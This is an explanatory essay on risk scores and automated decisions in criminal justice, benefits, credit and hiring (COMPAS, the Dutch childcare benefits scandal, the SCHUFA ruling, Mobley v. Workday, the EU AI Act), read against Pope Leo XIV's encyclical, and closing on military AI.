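The best-known system is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells it to courts and prison services and has published little about its workings. Outsiders who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. Developers build a score of this type roughly as follows:

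1. They choose an outcome to predict. This is often a new arrest within a fixed period, because courts have records of arrests but not of every crime.
2. They collect the files of past defendants, with the facts known at the time, such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and a record of what happened afterwards.
3. They measure how closely each fact goes with the outcome and give it a weight.
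4. For a new defendant, they add up the weights that apply. The total corresponds to an estimated probability.
5. They divide the range of totals into bands. COMPAS gives a number from one to ten, where five to seven means medium risk and eight or more means high risk.

The fifth step requires a moral judgment about whether, for example, a 35 per cent chance of rearrest counts as high. If the developers set the cut-off low, they will flag many people who would not have reoffended, but raising it means missing more people who will. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

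An official typically fills in the COMPAS questionnaire from the defendant's file and an interview, and the judge sees the score in a report before deciding. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but may not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a rival tool for decisions about release before trial, goes further and gives the judge a recommendation. It calculates scores from age and eight facts about criminal history, and each jurisdiction sets its own rules for turning them into a recommendation, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score*.

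None of these tools is very accurate. A common measure is how often a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A systematic review that covered six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found results between 64 and 73 per cent, so the tools rank the wrong person as the greater risk in about three pairs out of ten.

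These tools are also much simpler than the word "AI" suggests. Most use statistical methods that predate machine learning, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at the Pennsylvania parole board. A clerk could work out a PSA score on paper. Leo's point in paragraph 98, that even the designers of AI do not know what happens inside it, therefore does not apply to most of these tools. COMPAS is opaque because a company keeps its details private. The review raises the possibility of using language models to read clinical reports, and those models would be opaque in the way Leo means.

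Francis's list of data also does not quite match what risk assessment tools use. The tools leave out race but usually include age, and Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out race therefore does not guarantee that a tool treats racial groups fairly.

### ProPublica, Northpointe and two kinds of fairness

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked who had been charged with a new crime over the next two years. Among defendants who had not been charged, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who had been charged, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

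Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. The company argued that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and by that standard COMPAS did fairly well. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in 2017 how this was possible, using a relation between four quantities:

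false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and half of group A reoffend but only 30 per cent of group B do. In each group, the tool flags 60 per cent of the people who go on to reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. The tool is therefore fair by Northpointe's standard.

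| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| All people the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

A law-abiding member of group A is more than twice as likely to get a bad score as a law-abiding member of group B. This can happen even if nobody built prejudice into the tool. The same pattern appears in Broward County, where about 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. With those rates, the formula gives false positive rates of about 44 and 23 per cent, almost exactly what ProPublica reported.

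Developers can try to repair the difference by cleaning the data, adding a constraint during training or correcting the scores afterwards. But when p differs between the groups, the other three quantities cannot all be equal unless the tool makes no false alarms or catches nobody. If the developers bring group A's false positive rate down to 17 per cent and keep its flags as reliable as before, the tool will catch only about 129 of the 500 reoffenders in group A, while catching 60 per cent of those in group B. They could instead seek a better tool for group A, one that still catches 300 reoffenders but wrongly flags only 17 per cent of the rest. A flag would then be right 78 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B, so "high risk" would mean a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

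Someone therefore has to choose between the two measures. A judge who wants to rely on the label has reason to prefer Northpointe's, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to prefer ProPublica's, because he cares about his own chance of being wrongly flagged. Which of them has the stronger claim is not a mathematical question. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes further, arguing that the decision to predict at all, the outcome to predict and the measure of accuracy are all "normative exercises".

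Even p, the estimated probability of reoffending, is less reliable than it looks, because many crimes go unreported and the number of arrests depends partly on where the police patrol. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher recorded rate of reoffending even if they reoffend no more often than people elsewhere. Records of missed court dates are less prone to this distortion.

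The dispute changed research more than it changed courts. Computer scientists responded by developing formal measures of fairness, but people who test the tools in practice still mostly use Northpointe's kind of measure. A review of eleven studies found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three of the studies reported worse predictions for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ProPublica's kind of measure might have produced a different result. Courts still use the scores, and dozens of American jurisdictions now give judges the PSA.

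### The case for the algorithm

Human judges have faults too. Asylum judges reach very different results even when cases are assigned to them at random. In experiments, irrelevant numbers and the way a question is framed influence judges' decisions. Judges setting bail say they weigh many factors, but one early study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, in effect delegating the decision to another person.

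The strongest evidence here comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors. They trained an algorithm on pretrial cases from New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. They estimated that following the algorithm's risk ranking would reduce racial disparities and allow a court either to jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime, or to cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number.

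"Crime" in these estimates mostly means missing a court date. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers made use of similar cases that went to judges of differing strictness. This let them see how people whom strict judges would have jailed behaved when lenient judges released them. They found that stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most dangerous defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

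Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions in the cases where they made such mistakes would improve results, but the benefit of replacing every decision would depend on how bad one considers jailing people compared with releasing them.

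This is a problem for the argument from mercy. If the New York estimate is even half right, leaving the decision entirely to judges keeps many people in jail whom the algorithm would have released. Those people might reasonably prefer the algorithm, even though it has no compassion. The Pope can answer that a person must still be responsible for jailing someone, but a judge could bear that responsibility even if she were required to look at the algorithm's score first.

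The New York result also comes from a simulation of an algorithm built for the study, and the tools courts use may do worse. In a Wisconsin trial, the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions and were wrong more often.

### What judges did with the scores

The newest field experiment took place in four counties in Utah. Imai and colleagues arranged for judges to receive the PSA for some defendants, chosen at random, and not for others. They analysed 9,855 first arrests. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing or anyone to speak for the defendant. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in half the cases, the score.

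The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' counts. For the cases without a score, the researchers compared the judge's decision with a recommendation the judge never saw.

| | Judge had no score | Judge had the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 18% | 24% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Released when the PSA recommended it | 20% | 28% |

The score made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still refused most of its recommendations to release someone without bail. About 16 per cent of defendants in the first group and 17 per cent in the second faced a new arrest or citation within two years, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

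Whether the score improved the decisions depends on values. Imai and colleagues found that the more harmful a person considers cash bail, the stronger the case for giving judges the PSA. They also point out that ordinary risk scores estimate what will happen if the court does nothing, but not whether bail would change it. Two defendants may be equally likely to be rearrested if released, yet bail might stop one from committing a crime and make the other more likely to commit a crime. The researchers call people who would be rearrested with or without bail "hopeless".

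A 2025 study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang looked at 62 judges who could overrule an algorithm's score. Some did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges considered aggravating circumstances and violent charges that the tool had missed. The less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave.

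The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was the first of its kind and covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the PSA followed it about 70 per cent of the time, but they made no fewer errors than judges without it. The finding on errors held across race and gender.

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in 2003, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's finding that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, if judges had followed the scores strictly, fewer people would have gone to prison and reoffending would have risen slightly, but young defendants would have received relatively longer sentences.

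The judges' leniency toward young people looks very much like the mercy the popes describe. Youth raises a person's risk score, and it is also one of the best reasons to hope he will change. But the judges also departed from the scores to give Black defendants longer sentences.

The Virginia judges relied on the scores less over time, whereas Leo fears that people will get used to delegating. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign in the field evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But the evidence is thin. It comes from a few American tools, and most studies treat a judge's readiness to follow a score as fixed, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out. Such studies could easily miss a habit of following scores as it forms.

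### When a score becomes the decision

Formally, these courts stay at the mildest of the three degrees of delegation, in which software advises and a person decides. A judge who treats the score as one fact among others still exercises her own conscience. The score estimates the chance of a new arrest, but she must decide how much risk the public should accept for the sake of one man's freedom, and she delegates that decision if she lets the estimate determine it.

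To tell whether judges are still making the decision themselves, it is more useful to check whether they depart from a risk score when the file contains information the tool lacks than to count how often they follow it. The Wisconsin judges followed their scores in 70 per cent of cases, but they might have made many of the same decisions without them. In Utah, judges' decisions matched a score they had not used in 42 per cent of cases. European rules on automated decisions raise a similar question about how much a human contributed.

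Before a judge opens the case file, someone else has already made some of the moral choices: what to predict, where high risk begins and which kind of unfairness to tolerate. In paragraph 104 Leo XIV writes that every technical tool embodies choices through what it measures and ignores. Voters can hold a legislature responsible for these choices if it makes them openly, but if a company makes them and keeps them private, a judge who trusts the label "high risk" accepts the company's moral judgment without knowing what it is.

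A judge who jails a nineteen-year-old because his risk score is high has delegated the decision, however carefully she read the report. She makes the decision herself if she finds out that his age accounts for much of the score and asks what he has done since his arrest before deciding, even if she still jails him.

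## Deciding who gets a job, a loan or a benefit

Leo XIV lists decisions about loans and jobs in paragraph 102 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he says that automated systems know nothing of mercy. These decisions affect far more people than sentencing does. A judge who follows a risk score still has to sign the order, and the defendant's lawyer can ask her why, but people who are turned down for a loan or a job often get a two-line email and cannot tell whether a person read their application. European law on these decisions is fairly detailed.

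### What the Pope asks for

In paragraph 103, Leo XIV warns that if people fully delegated decisions on jobs, credit and public services to algorithms, an algorithm would in practice select who is worthy, and nobody would bear responsibility for the judgment. The exclusion of vulnerable people would then take on "a veneer of neutrality and objectivity" and become hard to object to. For example, a woman who thinks a benefits clerk dislikes foreigners can name him in a complaint, but if her payments were stopped because of a score, she would first have to find out that the score exists.

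In the same paragraph, Leo calls compassion, mercy and forgiveness "real political actions". He writes that empathy can be simulated, so a chatbot that turns down applicants kindly would not satisfy him.

Leo goes further in paragraph 104, arguing that a system that excludes people without any possibility of appeal is wrong in its design, not only in how someone uses it. In paragraph 105 he asks for clearly defined responsibility at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for a decision, so that it is possible to identify who must justify the decision, monitor it and repair any harm.

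Leo writes in paragraph 164 that when data and algorithms influence who gets credit, a job or a service, the decisions must be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight".

These three demands do not require a human to make the decision. A bank could meet them by explaining a computer's refusal of a loan, letting the customer challenge it before an employee, and opening the system to an inspector. The bank would fail the September standard if refusing a loan is a decision for conscience alone, but Leo has not said that it is, and his October list leaves out jobs and loans. The weaker standard is easier to defend here, since few people would want a bank clerk to search her conscience over a small loan. Its drawback, in Leo's own terms, is that people who never appeal will not receive mercy if it is available only on appeal.

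On 28 August 2026, Leo XIV told members of the International Institute of Administrative Sciences that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", and called this one of today's serious problems. He gave no example. The phrase could mean decisions about who lives and who dies, or decisions that shape how people live, but the second meaning better suits an audience of specialists in public administration.

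He also asked for an ethical framework for tools that are controlled by large companies and that the state "struggles to regulate". He casts the state as a regulator, but in the best-known European case the state ran the system itself.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated it. One branch of the tax administration grants and pays the benefit, checks claims and recovers overpayments. It pays in advance and settles up later, so a family may have to repay money it spent long ago.

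From 2013 the tax administration used a risk classification model to choose which claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines it as a system that scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of inaccuracy. In outline it worked like this:

1. Developers trained the model on earlier applications, some correct and some incorrect.
2. The model took in facts about the applicant. Income was one of them, and Dutch citizenship, yes or no, was another. A third was the age of the person's citizen service number, which people who move to the country as adults receive later than those born there.
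3. It gave each application a risk score.
4. A high score sent the application to an official for manual review.
5. The official reviewed the file with no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

The software never found anyone guilty of fraud, and formally a human always decided. But an official who knows that a claim scored badly because the hours look implausible can check the hours. If she knows only that the family is "high risk", she has to search the whole file for something wrong, and she may well find it in a year's worth of forms and receipts.

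Amnesty also describes a loop in which the model learned from its own results and flagged non-Dutch nationals more and more. This can happen if developers count every unchecked application as correct. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and 5 per cent of each group's applications contain errors. If officials check 1,000 applications from group A and 200 from group B, they find 50 errors in group A and 10 in group B, so the recorded error rates are 0.5 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The model then rates group A as five times as risky, officials check even more of its applications the next year, and the gap widens. Developers can prevent this by training only on checked applications and by having officials check some at random.

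The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory because the tax administration could have used less intrusive information. It found that the model had used nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018. In December 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data.

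### How much of the harm came from the model

Families were ruined mostly by what happened after a check. Officials read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit for that year. A parent who had received €8,000 and could not account for €300 of her own contribution had to repay all €8,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it allowed recovery in proportion to the error. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of the usual payment plans.

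Fraud teams also harmed people without using any score. In 2014, officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, treating them as a group.

The software also cannot have caused all of the wrongful accusations. By an early count, officials wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019, and the model did not exist for the first eight of those years. It also treated Dutch people with a second nationality as simply Dutch, so its citizenship indicator could not have singled out a Dutch-Moroccan mother, but officials could have, because the tax administration kept second nationalities on file without a legal basis.

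Amnesty puts more weight on the algorithm. Its researcher Merel Koning spoke of a "black hole of accountability", and Amnesty says the tax authorities had to prove the system was efficient, which gave them a reason to seize as much money as possible whether or not the accusations were true. That links the software to the harshness, but the model's role was to choose whom officials looked at, and it ranked foreigners and poorer people high. A parent picked at random would have faced the same all-or-nothing rule.

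The scandal is an awkward example for Leo's warning because people read the files and judges heard appeals. The parents were shown very little mercy, but the harshness began with the law, the officials and the courts, not the software. What Leo says in paragraph 103 about lost responsibility fits better, since for years nobody could or would tell parents what they had done wrong.

It also took people to stop it. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, warned in a 2017 internal memo that it was treating parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors ignored her. The National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case the same year, and from 2018 journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, helped by the parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, uncovered the rest. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"),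 in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

### Where compensation stands

Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for repairing the damage. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of ministerial answers to the lower house. About 60 per cent of them received the minimum of €30,000 after a full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. The operation had cost some €6.9 billion by then, including €1.7 billion in this basic compensation.

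The compensation scheme has also made errors. In a quick first check, officials turned away 14,805 parents whom they later recognised as victims. The newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved, reported in June 2026 that the ministry had also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for the real victims. The ministry did not expressly deny the finding but said nobody could settle the number without reassessing every file. The ministry will not ask for the money back. If NRC is right, there are at most about 24,000 genuine victims, close to the early count.

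Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as damage to their health. Work on these claims has sped up through a new online route, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). But four in five parents choose the slower route through a foundation, which completes about 300 claims a month but would need to complete 675, Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September. The government wanted to finish by the end of 2027. By October it expected to miss that date, and Palmen told parliament that each extra year would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

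Governments elsewhere still use risk profiling. Amnesty International (2026) gives the examples of Danish investigations into benefit fraud and French applications for residence permits.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

European law had a rule on automated decisions well before the encyclical. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person still has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

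The word "solely" weakens Article 22, because a company can have an employee click "approve" and argue that the article no longer applies. It can also split the work so that one firm does the calculation and another makes the decision.

The second arrangement came before the EU Court of Justice in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a loan to someone the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

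OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took no further action, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the European Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

On 7 December 2023 they ruled that it could. They went through the three parts of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
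2. It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did, and nobody disputed that it was profiling.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The score counts as the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges explained that any other reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted, the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. SCHUFA, which does know, would not have to explain it because legally it would not have made a decision.

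This is very close to what Leo asks for in paragraph 105, which came two and a half years later. Oddly, the ruling also means that although SCHUFA does the same calculation for every lender, whether it counts as a decision depends on what the lender does with the result.

The judges did not put a figure on "strongly", and a figure might mislead. If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, its staff may never look beyond the score, or they may study each application and find good reasons for the 95 refusals. As with the Wisconsin judges, it is more revealing to look at the exceptions and ask what the bank knew about the other five applicants. SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its customers consider the score important but not decisive on its own.

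The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, though it expressed serious doubts about the relevant provision. It did not rule that credit scoring is illegal.

### The right to an explanation

In a later case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked for the reasons. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people who are subject to automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian authorities agreed that the agency had to tell her more, but she could not get the order enforced, and a court in Vienna asked exactly what the agency had to tell her.

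On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a full description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for instance, that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract.

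That kind of explanation is useful because CK can check the facts and knows what she would have to change, but it does not justify the rule. She would still not know why moving house should make it harder to get a telephone. She would understand the decision better than the priorities built into the system, which Leo also wants people to examine.

The judges also limited SCHUFA's trade-secret defence. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria that people can look up.

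Both rulings leave out the many applicants whose cases a person decides. If a bank employee really examines the application and uses the score as one fact among several, Article 22 does not apply, and the right to an explanation under Article 15 becomes much less certain. The customer may then learn less about the score than if a machine had refused her.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main test in the United States is a lawsuit over hiring. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an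 hour after he applied.

American discrimination law applies mainly to employers, and Workday was not the employer in any of these cases. Judge Rita Lin still let the lawsuit go ahead in July 2024. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to its software the task of rejecting candidates, which hiring staff traditionally perform. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so.

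Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing, Lin called this "odd" because the argument seemed to expose the company to the laws of all fifty states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In the latest ruling, in June 2026, she allowed the claims under Californian law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

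On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the wider group claims, which it estimates could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Of the three features at issue, one compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the post, and the third points recruiters to past applicants. Workday says that two different companies built them, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

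SCHUFA made the same defence, that the supplier provides a number and the customer decides. This may be true of many employers. If a recruiter reads every application and uses the match only to decide where to start, she has kept the decision. But if she has 800 applications and reads only the top 40, the software has rejected the other 760, even if it labelled none of them a rejection. Workday is right that a court would need to know which of these happened at each employer. With 11,500 organisations using its software, that requirement may make a group claim unworkable, and few rejected applicants could afford a claim of their own.

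Another of its arguments is that applicants described the same experience, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it also means that an applicant cannot tell from the outside whether a machine scored her.

### Would people choose better?

Defenders of automated selection usually reply that it is cheaper, faster and less biased than human selection. But human recruiters set a low standard for fairness, since having a conscience does not always stop them from discriminating. When the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names.

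An experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), supports the reply, at least for one part of the process. Working with a recruitment company, they randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer (about 9.7 per cent got one, compared with 8.7 per cent). They were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to still be there after a month, and they reported sex discrimination by the interviewer about half as often. Among applicants given the choice, 78 per cent picked the AI.

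In every group, though, human recruiters read or listened to the interviews and decided whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI interviewer drew out more job-relevant information, which gave recruiters more to judge by. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the division of labour Leo recommends, in which a machine helps and a person decides, but it offers little evidence about leaving the choice to software. Applicants' reports of discrimination would also miss hidden bias in a ranking, because applicants would not notice it.

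*Hiring as Exploration*, by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, tested two kinds of algorithm for choosing whom to interview, using applications for professional jobs at a large American company. The conventional kind looked for people resembling those the company had hired before. Its picks were more likely to be hired than those of human screeners, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The other kind gave extra credit to applicants about whom the company had little data, so that the company could learn from interviewing them. Its picks were also more likely to be hired than the human screeners' picks, and it made the group of candidates more diverse.

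Both algorithms learned from the same company's records, so the difference in who got an interview came from a choice by the designers. There is no general answer to whether software is less biased than people, and there would be none even if everyone agreed on how to measure fairness, which ProPublica and Northpointe did not. An employer who buys a screening tool needs to know which kind of algorithm it uses, and she cannot learn that from a vendor's assurance that the tool is objective.

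A screening tool can also do harm on a larger scale than a prejudiced recruiter. The recruiter harms only the applicants she reviews, and they can apply to another company. If hundreds of companies use the same tool with the same settings, its mistake affects an applicant at all of them. But an inspector can run a million test applications through the tool and correct it once, which nobody can do with a recruiter.

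### What the EU AI Act requires now

The European Union's AI Act is meant to supply that kind of inspection. It came into force in August 2024, and lawmakers arranged for its duties to begin in stages. Some of them already apply:

- Since February 2025 the act has banned certain uses outright. They include social scoring, where someone rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting or out of all proportion, and systems that infer employees' emotions at work, apart from medical and safety uses.
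- Since August 2025 companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document them.
- Since August 2026 people have had the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A company that interviewed applicants in Europe with an AI voice would have to tell them.

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness, or help authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready.

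When the rules do apply, developers will have to test their data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The Dutch official, who saw a high score but no reasons for it, could not have provided this kind of oversight. Employers, banks and authorities must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

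The act also gives people the right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions in which a human played a real part, so it would fill the gap that the SCHUFA ruling left. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it while the high-risk rules are on hold. The new duties mostly won't apply to systems in use before the deadline until their makers change them significantly, although public authorities will eventually have to make theirs comply.

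### The law and the Pope's three demands

| Leo's demand | EU law today | EU law from December 2027 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Right to an explanation of a fully automated decision | Also covers decisions a person makes with a high-risk system | Lenders must give reasons; employers generally need not |
| Contestable | Right to human review of most fully automated decisions | No new general right of appeal | Mainly lawsuits over discrimination or wrong data |
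| Subject to oversight | Data protection authorities can investigate and fine | Trained overseers, records and inspections | Regulators and courts, mostly after the harm |

European law comes close to meeting the first demand, at least where a machine decides alone. The second is harder to assess. Article 22 gives a rejected borrower the right to put her case to a person, but it does not specify how that person should decide. Dutch parents had a right of appeal, but for years they lost because the judges applied the same rule as the officials, and that rule left no room for a different answer.

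Oversight is currently the weakest of the three. The Dutch data protection authority found that the use of nationality was unlawful and fined the minister, but the tax administration had dropped the indicator almost two years earlier. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, the part of European law that would require checks before a system harms anyone. Employers and banks can keep adopting these systems in the meantime, although Leo asks in paragraph 106 for robust legal frameworks and "a slower pace in adopting AI".

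All these rights also depend on a person knowing that a system has scored her. In Europe she can ask, and a company that makes fully automated decisions has to tell her. To belong to the collective in the Workday case, an applicant must show that the AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her. Workday says there is no evidence that the features did so for most of the 15,000 people who joined.

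## Choosing whom to kill in war

Pope Leo XIV leaves much less room for machines in decisions to kill, which the victim cannot appeal, than in decisions about jobs and loans. In paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he forbids people to entrust any lethal decision to artificial systems, because moral judgment is more than calculation. Pope Francis took the same position in 2024, saying that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", a line quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026).

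Leo adds reasons specific to war. He says autonomous weapons are becoming easier to deploy, which makes war more "feasible", even though armed force should be a last resort in self-defence. AI also makes conflict faster and more impersonal, and turns defence into the prediction of threats. He expects it to "accustom us to the idea that violence is inevitable" and that it only needs to be optimised. He expressed the same worry in September.

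Leo does not think a killing is right just because a human decided on it. "Just war" theory is the traditional Christian set of conditions under which a war could be justified. In paragraph 192 he calls it outdated because people have used it to justify any kind of war. But he keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense", so somebody may still have to decide whom to kill.

### Three criteria and three requirements

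Leo writes in paragraph 199 that a general appeal to ethics is not enough. He gives three criteria for judging military AI, and in paragraph 200 he derives three requirements from them. He does not pair them off, but they correspond fairly well:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Personal responsibility: those who design, train, authorise and use a system answer for their decisions | Traceable decisions, so that nobody can shift the blame to "the machine" |
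| Time for moral judgment: speed must not be the supreme aim when a decision is irreversible | Human control over lethal force that is "effective, self-aware and responsible" |
| Protection of civilians: nobody may confuse them with combatants or ignore the harm to them | A shared framework, including an international one, to curb the arms race and protect civilians |

Leo does not say how much time moral judgment needs. His remarks on civilians also apply to much more than AI, because he objects to any technology that makes it easier to attack people without seeing their faces. Artillery crews have attacked people that way for more than a century.

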